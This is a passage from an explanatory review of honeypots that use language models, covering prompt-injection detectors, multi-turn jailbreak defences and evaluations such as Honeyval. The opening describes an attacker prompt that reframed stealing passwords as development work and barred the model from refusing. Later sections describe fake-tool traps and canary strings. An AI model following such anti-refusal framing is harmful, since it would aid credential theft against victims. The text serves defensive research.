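The attackers also wrote the prompt to keep the model from refusing. According to Help Net Security, one part presented reading passwords and keys as ordinary development work. Another told the model to act as a companion devoted to its operator and banned words such as "illegal" from its replies. A day later, the model received a request from a different address to decode a script that installs cryptocurrency-mining software and was apparently written for camera servers.

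Symantec's decoy did not run the tools or the script, so the recording shows what the agent was designed to do but not how well it worked. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec does not say how many attackers or victims there were. The 127,000 requests don't indicate either number, because most were reconnaissance or attempts to use stolen keys and were unrelated to this agent.

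The request can also identify the harness. Zenity Labs received 18 requests whose headers named Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Since anyone can forge a header, the researchers also sent requests from a real copy of Codex to their own servers and found that the structure matched. This method is much more direct than the style comparisons and timing tests that Pasquini and colleagues needed, but it works only if the attacker chooses the decoy as the model for their agent.

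Some people who use a fake model may be innocent. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* reproduces a notice from the SANS Internet Storm Center about a decoy that somebody had added to a service offering "free" models. The decoy then received a genuine coding session, including file contents and the work history. The user may not have known that the model belonged to somebody else or that it was a honeypot. The usual assumption that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a decoy is therefore weaker here, and the logs can contain a stranger's confidential data.

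### Fake tools and canary strings

In a real application, the main danger is often an injected instruction that makes the company's own agent misuse its tools. A developer can detect this by adding a fake tool with a tempting name, such as "admin_shell" or "system_key_dump", to the list that the model receives. The tool does nothing and no task requires it, so the application raises an alarm if the model calls it.

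In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) includes such a detector in prompt-shield, an open-source program for detecting prompt injection. The paper claims "one hundred percent precision", meaning that every alarm is a real attack, on the grounds that no harmless request leads to the fake tools. The evidence for the detector is 20 unit tests, which check that the code recognises the tool names in different agent programs' formats. The tests don't measure how often a model calls a fake tool while handling harmless requests.

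A model can choose the wrong tool, particularly when its usual one fails and another appears to offer more access. This weakens the argument, which assumes that a model calls only the tools it needs. In Ghifiardi's group test, a legitimate agent used the decoy even though it had the correct key. A fake tool with an attractive name can lead a model to make the same mistake.

As with detectors for LLM agents, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose an agent handles a million requests, of which 100 contain an injected instruction, and half of those lead it to call the fake tool. This produces 50 correct alarms. If the agent also calls the tool by mistake in one of every 10,000 requests without an injection, there are about 100 false alarms, and only a third of all alarms are correct. For 99% precision, the agent would have to make this mistake less than about once in two million requests.

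The detector also has a second mode, which raises an alarm when the text given to the model merely mentions one of the names. A developer who asks what "admin_shell" does, or pastes in the program's own documentation, would trigger it. The software assigns this mode a confidence score of 0.95, which is a setting and not a measured success rate.

Even if the fake tools had high precision, they could still miss attacks. For example, an instruction to email a customer list to a stranger needs only the real email tool. An attacker who has read the public source code can also avoid the five default names, so an owner should replace them. A call to a fake tool is still useful evidence if the response is proportionate. The application can stop that one task and ask a person to review it, which would briefly delay an honest user. Automatically closing the user's account would be much harder to justify.

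Canary strings detect leaks of hidden text. The developer puts a long random string in the system prompt, and ordinary code searches every reply for it. If the string appears, the model has revealed at least part of its instructions. Munirathinam traces the popularity of this method to Rebuff, an open-source project from 2023.

A random string is very unlikely to appear by chance, so false alarms about the leak itself are rare. But a leak doesn't prove that the user is an attacker, since a model may quote its instructions when answering an innocent question about what it can do. An attacker can also easily avoid the check by asking for a summary of the instructions, which will probably leave out a meaningless string, or by asking the model to write every word backwards. If the reply is streamed, the application has to check text before showing it, or the user may read most of the prompt before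 the alarm.

InferD puts canary strings in some of its replies to anyone using a planted key. If a string later appears in another request, a model has probably processed the stolen reply. No string reappeared this way during the eight weeks.

### Misleading people who attack a chatbot

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the user begins with harmless questions and moves towards the real request in small steps, so no single message looks dangerous enough to block. A refusal also helps the attacker, who learns which wording failed. Two research groups propose giving these users responses that look helpful instead.

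Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HoneyTrap*, divide the work among four agents:

1. The Threat Interceptor meets suspicious questions with delays and ambiguous replies.
2. The Misdirection Controller gives answers that seem useful but contain nothing the attacker can apply.
3. The Forensic Tracker looks for patterns in the conversation and passes them to the other agents.
4. The System Harmonizer decides how strongly the system should respond as the conversation develops.

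If the system classifies a question as harmless, it answers normally. Li and colleagues tested the system on 100 attacks and 100 harmless conversations of three to ten turns. They report that HoneyTrap reduced the attack success rate by an average of 68.77% compared with other defences. If that is a relative reduction, HoneyTrap would let through about nine attacks for every 30 that another defence let through. The four models in the test, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are several generations old, and newer models may refuse more of these attacks without an added defence.

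The researchers also introduce two measures of deception. Mislead Success Rate measures how well the system misdirects attackers, and Attack Resource Consumption measures how much of their time and computing it uses. HoneyTrap improved these by 118.11% and 149.16%. But long conversations also cost the defender money, since the chatbot's owner pays for every reply, while an attacker spends only time if the chatbot is free to use.

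Li and colleagues say the system does this without affecting harmless queries, but their own examples show how hard that is. They treat a request for an article about a politician's substance abuse as harmless, while the attack in their main illustration ends with a request for an article claiming that presidents are addicts. Only the second asks for an accusation, but a system could easily confuse them. Even if the system raised no false alarms in 100 harmless conversations, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%.

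Such an error is also more harmful than an ordinary refusal. A nurse who asks about a dangerous dose and gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere. If the chatbot gives a deliberately vague answer that seems complete, the nurse may rely on it.

*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (Wu, Wang and Liao, 2025) uses questions as bait. The system first sorts the user's message into one of 13 sensitive topics and estimates how close it is to a harmful act. The protected model writes its reply, and a filter rewrites any part that somebody could use to cause harm. A second model, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, then adds a question designed to reveal the user's intention. If a user asks about the history of counterfeiting, for example, it might ask which part of the process interests them most. Another model judges from the answers whether the user is dangerous.

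In a test of multi-turn jailbreaks, the system stopped 98.05% of attacks, compared with 19.96% for GPT-4o's own defences. The test did not measure the bait and the filter separately. A filter that removes every usable instruction could stop most attacks by itself, so the result doesn't show that the bait questions helped.

The cost to honest users is unknown because the dataset contained no harmless messages. Wu and colleagues define their main measure, the Defense Efficacy Rate, as:

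DER = (attacks blocked + harmless messages allowed) / all messages

Without harmless messages, this measure is the share of attacks blocked, so a chatbot that refused everything would score 100%. On realistic traffic, where attacks are rare, a system can score well while missing most of them. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are attacks. A system that blocks 98 of them but wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless messages scores 95.0%, while one that blocks only 20 attacks and no harmless messages scores 99.9%. An owner therefore needs to see the share of attacks missed and the share of harmless messages blocked separately.

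The measure of the bait is also confusing. Wu and colleagues combine an attractiveness score, A, and a score for how usable the reply is for causing harm, F:

HUS = 2 × A × F / (A + F)

They call the result the Honeypot Utility Score, which suggests that higher is better, but a high F means a dangerous reply. They also define A backwards, with 0 for a user who clearly follows the bait and 1 for a user who ignores it. Their A of 0.0818 means the bait worked very well by this definition, but hardly worked at all if A means what its name suggests. With F at 0.0750, the combined score is about 0.078, which makes sense only as a penalty, where lower is better.

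Wu and colleagues describe their paper as a simple preprint without large-scale measurements. A useful next test would be to run the filter with and without the bait on ordinary conversations, including those of doctors, security researchers and others with good reasons to ask about dangerous subjects. These users are the most likely to answer a bait question in detail and so look like attackers.

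## How honeypots are evaluated

Wu and colleagues tested their chatbot defence without any harmless messages, so the score does not measure how the system treats honest users. Many honeypot studies similarly report an accurate number without the comparison needed to interpret it. Bridges and colleagues grouped the evaluation measures in use by October 2025 under four criteria.

| Criterion | Usual measures | Main weakness |
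|---|---|---|
| Believability | User studies, or how close the decoy's output is in meaning to real output | Few participants, who often know they are looking for a decoy |
| Fidelity | Character-by-character comparison, command success rates, delays | The result holds only for the commands tested |
| Attacker cost and intelligence gained | Session length and the variety of ATT&CK techniques in a public deployment | Most visitors are scripts, and a short session has several explanations |
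| Defender cost | Tokens, delays at the model provider, hardware | Leaves out the staff time needed to run the decoy and read its logs |

Bridges and colleagues treat the last two criteria as the measures of success, because a honeypot is worth running only if it wastes an attacker's resources or produces new intelligence at an acceptable cost. Believability and fidelity help explain why attackers leave. For example, InferD, the imitation of AI services, gave fixed replies that were easy to recognise, yet it captured a new credential-stealing program. Its owner would have learned less from a more convincing server that attracted only familiar scripts.

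The same criterion covers the attacker's costs and the intelligence the honeypot's owner gathers, but the two don't always rise together. An agent stuck in endlessly nested folders costs the attacker money, but the owner learns little from watching it open more of them.

### Comparing replies with a real machine

The simplest test is to send the same commands to a decoy and a real machine and compare the text they return. Many researchers use the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. This distance doesn't measure whether the decoy's answer is correct. If a real machine counts 3 matching lines in a file and the decoy answers 4, the distance is only 1, although the decoy is wrong. If the two machines are tested at different times and correctly report 09:14:02 and 17:38:55, the distance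 is 6.

Comparing the meaning of replies works better. According to Bridges and colleagues, Weber and colleagues represented each reply's meaning as a list of numbers and found that the similarity between simulated and real replies strongly predicted whether their five student judges were convinced.

Either method needs a fixed set of commands, and every group has chosen its own. Malhotra used 138 commands that he considered representative, while Weber and colleagues collected more than 1,400 pairs of requests and replies, covering 230 underlying commands. *HoneyGPT* improved on this by using 1,489 commands from real attacks, but they had been recorded by Cowrie. If an attacker left because Cowrie failed at the fourth command, the recording ends there, so replaying it cannot show what the attacker would have done after a better reply.

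Scores for single replies also make a decoy look more reliable than it is over a whole session. In the *HoneyGPT* replay, Cowrie responded to 97% of commands but got through only 82% of sessions without a failure. If a decoy has a probability q of answering each command correctly, and its mistakes are independent, then:

chance of a session of n commands without a mistake = qⁿ

With q at 0.95, a session of 20 commands has only a 36% chance of being free of mistakes.

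Wang and colleagues classify "temptation" as a measure of deception. It is the share of attacks that succeeded, among those where the output followed the operating system's logic. HoneyGPT scored higher than a real machine, so temptation is a poor test of realism. It fits better as a measure of intelligence gained, since attackers who succeed may go on to reveal more.

Sladić, Valeros and colleagues (2025) wrote 12 tests for the Linux shell in *VelLMes* and ten each for its imitations of a MySQL database, a POP3 mail server and a web server. A test checks whether the reply contains an expected piece of text, whether its length is reasonable, or whether the replies to several commands agree. Because the tests don't compare whole texts, they allow for harmless variation, but a reply could contain the expected words and still be strange in other ways.

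Each test ran twice, once in a long session with the other tests and once in a fresh session. On the web server, GPT-4 passed nine of ten tests in the long session and four of ten in fresh ones. On the mail server, it passed five in both kinds of session, while the older GPT-3.5 passed eight. There were too few tests to rank the models, but the results show that a score means little unless the study states the protocol and how much history the model received.

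### Asking people

*VelLMes* also reports what Sladić and colleagues believe is the largest test of a honeypot on human attackers. The 89 participants took a university class in computer security. A web page randomly connected each participant to either a real Ubuntu machine or shelLM, the group's LLM-powered shell, which used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in this test. They had to steal the key to a cryptocurrency wallet without being detected, then say whether the machine was real. The researchers told them beforehand that it might be a honeypot, but not that a language model might be behind it.

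| Machine | Participants who called it a honeypot | Participants who called it real |
|---|---|---|
| Real Ubuntu (46 participants) | 30 (65.2%) | 16 (34.8%) |
| shelLM (43 participants) | 30 (69.8%) | 13 (30.2%) |

The paper's main result is that about 30% of those who used the decoy took it for a real system. That figure alone is a poor measure of the decoy's success, because only 35% of the group that used the real machine thought it was real. Overall, 46 of the 89 participants (52%) answered correctly, which is about what they would have achieved by guessing.

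The two groups differ by 4.6 percentage points, but they are so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 points in the decoy's favour to 24 points against it. The results are therefore consistent with either a decoy that nobody can distinguish from Ubuntu or one that attackers recognise fairly often.

The participants' reasons suggest that the exercise made them suspicious. Some who used the real machine complained about "many files with juicy names" or said the solution was too easy. Those who correctly identified shelLM were more likely to have found real faults, such as a command that worked only sometimes or an alias they could not set. Sladić and colleagues think that without this bias, closer to half of the participants would have called their machine real, with Ubuntu ahead. They admit that this is hard to verify and that they don't know how to design an experiment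 without such bias.

Leaving out the warning would help. Johnson and colleagues did this with LIMBOSH, but they had only four participants. Stratosphere IPS's *Large Language Models as Defensive Honeypots* describes a comparison of Ubuntu, Cowrie and shelLM with 34 people, or about eleven per system. Including an ordinary honeypot such as Cowrie is a good idea because it would show whether the language model improves on one. But the groups need to be far larger. A researcher would need about 330 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 75% in the share of people who suspect a decoy.

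### Watching the internet

Public deployments get many visitors, but few do anything that would test a language model. The two Cowrie datasets used in the *HoneyGPT* replay contained more than six million attacks but only 9,853 valid sessions after login (0.58% of the attacks in one dataset and 0.048% in the other). After cleaning and combining the data, Wang and colleagues had 160 sessions left, which suggests that many of the valid sessions were near-copies. Bridges and colleagues call this shortage of informative traffic a "data desert".

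Sladić and colleagues had the same problem when they ran ten copies of shelLM on servers in Frankfurt for five days in February 2025. Of 2,825 attack sessions, 151 were fully interactive and usable. In 83 of these, a script transferred a file and disconnected. Another 46 consisted of a single attempt to change a password, 21 came from a variant of the Mirai botnet, and one came from a human.

The paper reports that shelLM answered 98.91% of 276 commands correctly. The three automated groups account for all 276, so this figure appears to leave out the seven commands the human typed, one of which shelLM got wrong. Including those seven would lower the score only slightly, to 98.6%. The score mostly measures how well the decoy handles scripts, and one human session is far too little data to estimate how well it handles people.

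The shortage also makes session length hard to interpret. The script that tried to change a password would have disconnected after one command on a real server too. Other visitors leave because they notice a fault, or because they believe the decoy is real but find nothing they want, as a cryptocurrency miner might on a machine without a graphics card. An agent may have reached its spending limit. All of these sessions can look the same in the log, so an increase in average length, such as the rise from about three commands to almost six for Guan and colleagues, doesn't show how many attackers the decoy fooled.

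The owner can help separate these explanations by running a real, isolated server next to the decoy and assigning visitors to one or the other at random. Suppose 40% of visitors to the decoy leave right after listing the running programs, and 38% of visitors to the real server leave at the same point. The decoy's list is probably not driving them away. If only 10% leave the real server at that point, the list is worth checking. This method works for common scripts, but an owner who sees one human or agent in several weeks will need a long time to collect enough data.

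### Honeyval

Researchers can get around the shortage by supplying their own attackers. The most complete attempt is *Honeyval*, published in May 2026 and since revised, from a group at ETH Zurich, Google and other organisations. It tests decoys that imitate web backends, the programs that store and process data behind a website or app.

The group took 16 backends from BaxBench, a collection of tests for code written by language models. The backends include a calculator, a forum, a shopping cart and a login service. Each comes with a formal specification of the requests it accepts, so every decoy has a definite system to imitate and the group can compare runs.

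The attacking agent also has a definite goal. Depending on the backend, it must place a script on the server, delete a database table, change the administrator's password or steal data stored in a visitor's browser. In the main task, the agent pursues this goal against the decoy and can't succeed, because there is no real system to break into. The researchers record its requests, both sides' costs and how often the agent reports a honeypot.

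Two control tasks make these numbers easier to interpret:

- The agent attacks real versions of the same backends, some with the flaw and some without. An agent too weak to exploit a real flaw might also fail to notice a poor decoy, and its wandering could look like successful deception. This task also shows how often the agent mistakes a real application for a honeypot.
- The decoy answers ordinary, harmless requests from the backend's own test suite. A decoy tuned to mislead attackers may stop behaving like the application, and anyone could then recognise it without attacking.

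The researchers used four attackers. Two ran in the researchers' own simple harness, one with Gemini 3 Flash and one with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other two were ready-made coding agents, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. The researchers gave all four the specification, warned them that the target might be a honeypot, and told them to report it and leave if they thought it was one. Each attacker attacked every decoy five times per backend, for a total of 80 runs per attacker-decoy pair.

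The controls confirm that the ready-made agents were capable. Claude Code exploited 98.8% of the flawed applications and Gemini CLI 88.8%. The simple harness did worse, with 68.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and 58.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, so its results are weaker evidence about skilled attackers.

#### Longer interactions

On average, the agents sent 78.5 requests to a decoy run by a language model and 30.7 to a simple one with fixed rules. Gemini 3 Flash in the simple harness sent almost six times as many requests to the model-run decoys as to the rule-based ones, while Gemini CLI sent about 1.7 times as many. Part of the difference comes from the agents' instructions, which told them to leave when they recognised a decoy. They recognised the rule-based decoys very often, so better concealment alone made the interactions longer.

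The averages for each model behind the decoy are more surprising:

| Model behind the decoy | Requests per interaction | Reported as a honeypot | Ordinary tests passed | Median delay | Agent's cost divided by decoy's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 16% | 97.5% | 3.3 s | 2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72 | 30% | 91.3% | 13.7 s | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78 | 21% | 85.0% | 3.7 s | 2.0 |
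| Qwen 3.5 9B | 82 | 33% | 76.2% | 9.6 s | 3.4 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 91 | 21% | 71.2% | 4.3 s | 8.9 |

The agents stayed longer with decoys that passed fewer ordinary tests. Five models are too few to establish a rule, and the paper doesn't discuss the pattern. A plausible explanation is that an agent may try again in several ways after a wrong or confusing reply. Those extra requests would count as engagement but give the owner little information about the attacker's methods. A longer interaction is therefore weak evidence of a better decoy, even in a controlled test.

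#### Detection and cost

Agents reported the model-run decoys as honeypots in 24% of runs on average, and in fewer than 40% for 16 of the 20 pairings. The other four pairings all involved Gemini CLI, which in a further experiment reported 33% of the decoys run by Gemini 3 Flash as honeypots, but also 26% of the real applications. As in the study of 89 people, the detection rate should be read together with the false-alarm rate.

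In their logs, the agents often cited slow responses and replies that contradicted the specification or an earlier answer. But the decoy with the longest delay was not the one they reported most often, and the researchers found no clear link between detection and either delay or test results.

On average, an agent cost 3.5 times as much to run as the decoy it attacked. The median across the 20 pairings was lower, at about 2.2, because GPT 5.4 Nano, a very cheap model, raises the average. In four pairings the agent cost less than the decoy. The worst of these for the defender was Claude Haiku 4.5 against Gemini 3 Flash in the simple harness, where the agent cost 28% as much as the decoy.

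The decoys could cost less to run, because this basic design resends the whole conversation with every request. The ratio covers only conversations with agents, but a public decoy also has to handle scans, and an attacker who uses a hijacked model pays nothing. An owner can use the ratio to compare decoys but needs a separate estimate of the total cost.

#### Changing the design

The researchers then added parts like those in the standard design and tested them against Gemini CLI. With "history routing", a model decides whether each request depends on earlier ones and, if not, leaves the history out of the prompt. With templates, a model chooses a prepared reply where one fits. With caching, the decoy reuses replies from other experiments. They tried each addition with Gemini 3 Flash and with DiffusionGemma, an open-weight model they ran on a single graphics card.

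| Decoy | Reported as a honeypot | Ordinary tests passed | Delay | Requests per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, basic | 38% | 97% | 2.5 s | 83 |
| with history routing | 66% | 61% | 8.8 s | 110 |
| with templates | 41% | 96% | 4.4 s | 80 |
| with caching | 59% | 81% | 2.5 s | 77 |
| DiffusionGemma, basic | 50% | 89% | 0.6 s | 82 |
| with history routing | 82% | 28% | 0.9 s | 130 |
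| with templates | 51% | 59% | 0.5 s | 80 |
| with caching | 79% | 81% | 0.2 s | 79 |

History routing did badly with both models. It should have saved tokens, but the routing decision adds a model call, and a wrong decision leaves out history the decoy needs. It also produced the longest interactions in the table, which again shows that interaction length can be misleading on its own. Caching made DiffusionGemma much faster, making it the fastest decoy, but also made it much easier to recognise and one of the least convincing. This would be expected if stored replies ignore what the attacker has changed.

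The group also adapted Trapster, an existing open-source honeypot, to the same task. Gemini CLI recognised the language-model version of Trapster as a honeypot in 99% of runs. The researchers had expected a poor result because Trapster passes its model only the path of each web address, and not the rest of the request.

When the decoy's model was told to convince attackers that the application was secure, interactions grew from 78.5 to 101.9 requests, but detection rose from 24% to 45%. When it was told to try prompt injection, interactions shrank to 49.1 requests and detection rose to 50%.

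One reason emerged in the control task, where Gemini 3 Flash also put injections into its replies to harmless requests. Its pass rate on ordinary tests fell from 97% to 23%. GPT 5.4 Nano hardly changed its behaviour, and agents detected it about as often as before. An owner can't assume an instruction tested on one model will have the same effect on another.

#### What Honeyval leaves out

All 16 targets are small web backends, so the results don't cover shells, which were the focus of much of the earlier research and where editors, downloads and running programs cause the hardest problems. The researchers also acknowledge that testing with human experts might lead to different conclusions, and that the test doesn't represent large-scale, untargeted attacks. The results therefore show how decoys perform against Tier 2 attackers, but have little bearing on bots or skilled people.

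Gemini CLI exploited real flaws about as often without the full specification (85%) as with it (86%), but its runs without the specification cost more because it had to discover the interface first.

Its agents also knew that honeypots existed but not what to look for, whereas Cordeiro and colleagues found that a list of known fingerprints made agents far better at recognising decoys. More capable attackers were available by October 2026, and Tracebit's results suggest that stronger models are harder to mislead. The detection rates are best read as a lower limit on how often a practised attacker would recognise a honeypot. Attackers can practise on Honeyval itself because it is public. The paper acknowledges this risk but considers it limited.

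### What a new study should report

No single score covers all four criteria, but a useful minimum is not very long:

- **The setup:** the exact system imitated, the model and its version, the full prompt, and what the attackers knew about honeypots in general and this one in particular.
- **Two comparisons:** the same tests on a real machine and on an ordinary honeypot with customised settings. Without the real machine, nobody can interpret a detection rate. Without the ordinary honeypot, nobody can tell what the language model added.
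- **The attackers' ability:** how often they exploit a real target with the same flaw, and how often they call a real target a decoy.
- **Fidelity over time:** how many commands the decoy handles before its first contradiction, and its typical and slowest delays beside those of the real machine.
- **Interaction and intelligence:** the spread of session lengths for each type of visitor, with repeated failures counted separately, and the techniques or malware that the comparison honeypot did not capture.
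- **The whole cost:** model calls, hardware and staff time, including the cost of traffic that taught the owner nothing, and the attacker's bill as a separate figure.
- **Uncertainty:** the number of runs or participants and a range for each main result.
- **The date and version tested:** a decoy that changes its own settings needs new measurements after each change, because the old results describe a different system.

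## Honeypots that change themselves

A self-improving honeypot uses what it has recorded to change its own configuration or behaviour. Researchers apply words such as "adaptive" to many systems that do much less. Pittman and Alaee (2023), in *To What Extent Are Honeypots and Honeynets Autonomic Computing Systems?*, found that "dynamic", "intelligent", "learning" and "adaptive" overlap in the literature, and that even adaptive honeypots need people at various points. Asking what changes and how long the change lasts is more useful than relying on these labels.

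### Sessions, settings and weights

A decoy adapts within a session when its behaviour depends on what the current attacker has done. The router built by Saengtong and colleagues sends some commands to a stronger model, and *HoneyGPT* updates its record of the machine it simulates after each command. Both follow rules that their developers fixed in advance, so the rules don't change from one attacker to the next.

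Reconfiguration happens between sessions, when a person or a program rebuilds the decoy with different services, files or prompts. In a thesis by Benedetti, a language model receives the name and description of an attack technique, then chooses the new machine's size and services and writes its start-up script. These go into a tested template for Terraform, a program that builds cloud machines from text files. The template leaves less room for error than a configuration written from scratch, but the start-up script still needs checking because the new machine will run it.

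Retraining changes the model's weights, for example by fine-tuning it on last month's sessions. This can improve replies that no rule covers, but it can also make good replies worse. An owner can't compare two sets of weights line by line, as they could two settings files. Training on the decoy's own replies would also teach the model to repeat its mistakes. AgentSnare's small model learned from simulated attacks before its tests, so it doesn't count as a decoy that retrains itself.

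### The two proposed loops

Bridges and colleagues propose two feedback loops, both of which depend on reliable automatic labelling of attacks. The honeypot-to-SOC loop sends the results to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's real machines. A classifier labels each recorded session, and a program converts the labels into a form the live defences can use to look for the same behaviour. The retrieval system by Lanka and colleagues already does part of this. However, the honeypot-to-SOC loop that Bridges and colleagues describe sends information only one way. To complete the loop, the SOC would have to report which rules caught attacks and which raised false alarms.

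The honeypot-to-honeypot loop sends the results back to the decoy:

1. The decoy runs with one configuration and records its visitors.
2. A classifier labels what they did.
3. A program measures how much of it was new.
4. When little new behaviour is arriving, the program chooses another configuration and deploys it.
5. The new configuration produces new recordings, and the process repeats.

A mistake in the honeypot-to-SOC loop can block a customer or hide an intruder on a real server. A mistake in the other loop mostly wastes some of the decoy's running time, as long as the program can't change the controls that isolate it.

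Bridges and colleagues also suggest two longer-term projects. One is a network of honeypots that share their findings and reconfigure themselves, which would need to protect each owner's private data. The other is reconfiguration during an attack. If a program could predict an intruder's next step, it could prepare the imaginary machine to steer them. For example, an intruder who has just found a database password might next find a database that accepts it.

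### Learning which reply to give

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns to prefer the actions that earn more. Researchers applied it to honeypots long before language models were available to write the replies. *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (Möller, 2025) describes an early system by Wagener and colleagues that could allow an attacker's command, block it, substitute another result or insult the attacker.

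Pauna and Bica (2014), in *RASSH*, presented an SSH honeypot that learns from its interactions with attackers. It used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, Q, of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. After every action, the program adjusts the estimate:

new Q = old Q + α × (r + γ × best next Q − old Q)

Here r is the reward just received, α controls how quickly the program learns, and γ controls how much later rewards count. Suppose the current estimate for blocking a download is 10. The program blocks one, receives a reward of 4, and reaches a situation whose best action has an estimated value of 12. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the estimate rises to 10.48. After many such adjustments, the honeypot has a table of preferred replies, which it keeps for later visitors.

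According to Möller, RASSH's reward depended mainly on session length because its developers assumed that longer sessions would reveal more. Möller describes the reward in Asguard, a later SSH honeypot, in the same way. But *Asguard* (Touch and Colin, 2021) describes a trade-off between keeping the attacker connected, collecting information and avoiding compromise. The difference matters because a reward based only on session length gives the program no incentive to refuse a dangerous command.

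*Using reinforcement learning to conceal honeypot functionality* describes a deployed honeypot that learned from live attacks which replies get past the checks malware uses to recognise decoys. The task was narrow, and a script that runs the same check every time gives the honeypot many chances to find the right reply.

A honeypot that learns also starts with no experience to guide its replies. *Q-Cowrie*, a modified version of Cowrie, avoids starting with random replies by getting its initial estimates from a simulation based on recorded attacks. The recordings can show what attackers usually type next, but not how they would have reacted to replies the original honeypot never gave.

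### Deciding how far to engage

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Adaptive Honeypot Engagement through Reinforcement Learning of Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, consider a network of decoys beside a company's real network. In a Markov decision process, the outcome of an action depends only on the current state. The semi-Markov version also allows the time spent in each state to vary, which is useful here because an attacker may stay on one machine for seconds or hours.

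The example has 13 states. Eleven represent honeypots, one represents the entire real network, and one means that the attacker has left. At each honeypot, the defender can eject the attacker, only record them, or engage them at a low or high level of interaction. If the attacker is on the real network, the defender can eject them or try to lure them into the decoys. The defender changes action only when the attacker moves on, which makes the change harder to notice.

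The reward has two parts: r₁ covers the immediate cost of the action, and r₂ is the value of the information gained per unit of time, minus the cost of keeping up the deception. If the attacker stays for time τ, the total is:

reward = r₁ + r₂ × (1 − e^(−γτ)) / γ

In this formula, γ is the rate at which information loses value. With γ at 0.1, the first ten minutes count as 6.3 minutes at full value, and the next ten add only 2.3. The formula is better than rewarding length alone, but it still assumes that an attacker who stays keeps revealing something.

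With known probabilities, the best policy used high interaction only at the database honeypot, the attacker's main target. It used low interaction at the three honeypots connected to the real network. In the long run, the simulated attacker spent 91% of its time among the decoys, including 41% at the database. Huang and Zhu conclude that the extra information is worth a small risk of letting the attacker through to the real network. This conclusion depends on the costs and probabilities in their model, which a company would have to replace with its own.

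They then used Q-learning for a defender who doesn't know the probabilities. Averaged over 100 simulated runs, one tracked estimate approached the correct value after about 400 steps. If each real attacker moved between machines five times, 400 steps would take 80 attackers. In the main demonstration, the program also chose a random action 20% of the time to keep testing alternatives. On a real network, some of those random actions could let an attacker escape or end a valuable session.

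The study involved no live attackers. It also assumed that the defender always knows where the attacker is, even on the real network. A defender who knew this would already have solved much of the problem honeypots are meant to help with.

### Adding a language model

Reinforcement learning can choose an action while a language model writes the text. In July 2026, Corbett and Zargari's *AI-Driven Honeypot* still called the combination of AI and reinforcement learning relatively unexplored. Möller describes one example, GASH, which combines a deep Q-network with GPT-4o. A deep Q-network estimates the Q values with a neural network, which helps when there are too many situations for a table. GPT-4o writes replies to the attacker's commands, and the system adapts within a single service. Möller reports no results from live attackers for GASH.

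In Möller's own design, ADLAH, a simple sensor receives the first packets of a connection, and a deep Q-network decides whether to start a high-interaction honeypot for that visitor. The prototype works, but Möller had too little live data to test it at scale. The network's reward is the number of log entries produced, so a noisy scanner can earn it more than a skilled intruder who types three important commands. Möller acknowledges this and wants to reward novelty and significance instead.

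*Network- and Device-Level Cyber Deception for Contested Environments Using RL and LLMs* (Sahu, Paul and Macwan, 2026) comes closer to joining the two methods. The system protects a simulated electricity grid from an attacker who can already intercept its control traffic. A reinforcement-learning program changes the routers' settings to send the attacker to decoys, where GPT-4 imitates the grid controllers. Sahu and colleagues describe this as a closed feedback loop that improves over time.

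The routing program learned to redirect the attacker in fewer steps, with its best version averaging 14.6 in the basic simulation, compared with 30.4 for random choices. The evidence that the language model improved itself is much weaker. At first, GPT-4 responded to a network scan only with a message that the command had been executed. People then revised the "personality file", the text that sets the model's behavior, until GPT-4 produced a full scan report. The printed example of the better reply is inconsistent, since it describes three machines but gives the total as eight.

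The score that connects the two halves is also doubtful. Sahu and colleagues use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a given text, and convert it into a "probability of deception":

P = 1 − 1 / (1 + 10 × e^(−perplexity))

A model can be good at predicting a reference text without fooling an attacker. The reported perplexity also falls from 5.07 to 0.12, which is impossible because perplexity can't be lower than 1, the score for predicting every token with certainty. The last value gives a P of 0.90, but the highest P the formula allows for a valid perplexity is about 0.79.

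Sahu and colleagues multiply the routing reward by P to discourage the program from sending attackers to a poor decoy. This has the opposite effect whenever the reward is negative. A reward of −10 becomes −9 with a convincing decoy but only −0.6 with an unconvincing one, so the program is penalized less for choosing the unconvincing decoy.

All the attackers were simulated. The design also freezes the routing policy at deployment, so the policy would stop learning. Training in a more realistic laboratory was never completed because a single episode took up to 15 to 20 minutes and the full training would have taken weeks.

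None of the systems described here has been shown to complete the full loop, in which a honeypot labels live sessions, chooses a new configuration based on the results, deploys it without human help, and then demonstrates that the new version collects better intelligence than the old one. Some have learned from live attackers which reply to give, and others have learned in simulation where to send an attacker.

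### What the system should try to maximise

A learning system optimises whatever its reward measures. If the reward is session length, it can learn to stall. Adding two seconds to each of 50 replies lengthens a session by 100 seconds, but the owner learns nothing from the delay. Rewarding the number of requests is no better. In the *Honeyval* tests, a program that maximised requests would have chosen history routing, the addition that made decoys easiest to recognise.

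Bridges and colleagues suggest information gain, a measure of how new the observed attack sequences are compared with earlier ones. They give no formula. A simple version scores a technique by its surprise:

surprise = −log₂(p)

Here p is the share of earlier observations that used the same technique. A technique found in half of them scores 1 bit, and one found in one of every thousand scores about 10 bits. A new technique would have a p of zero and an infinite score, so the program needs an estimate of how likely a new technique is.

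The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, provides one:

chance that the next observation is new ≈ n₁ / N

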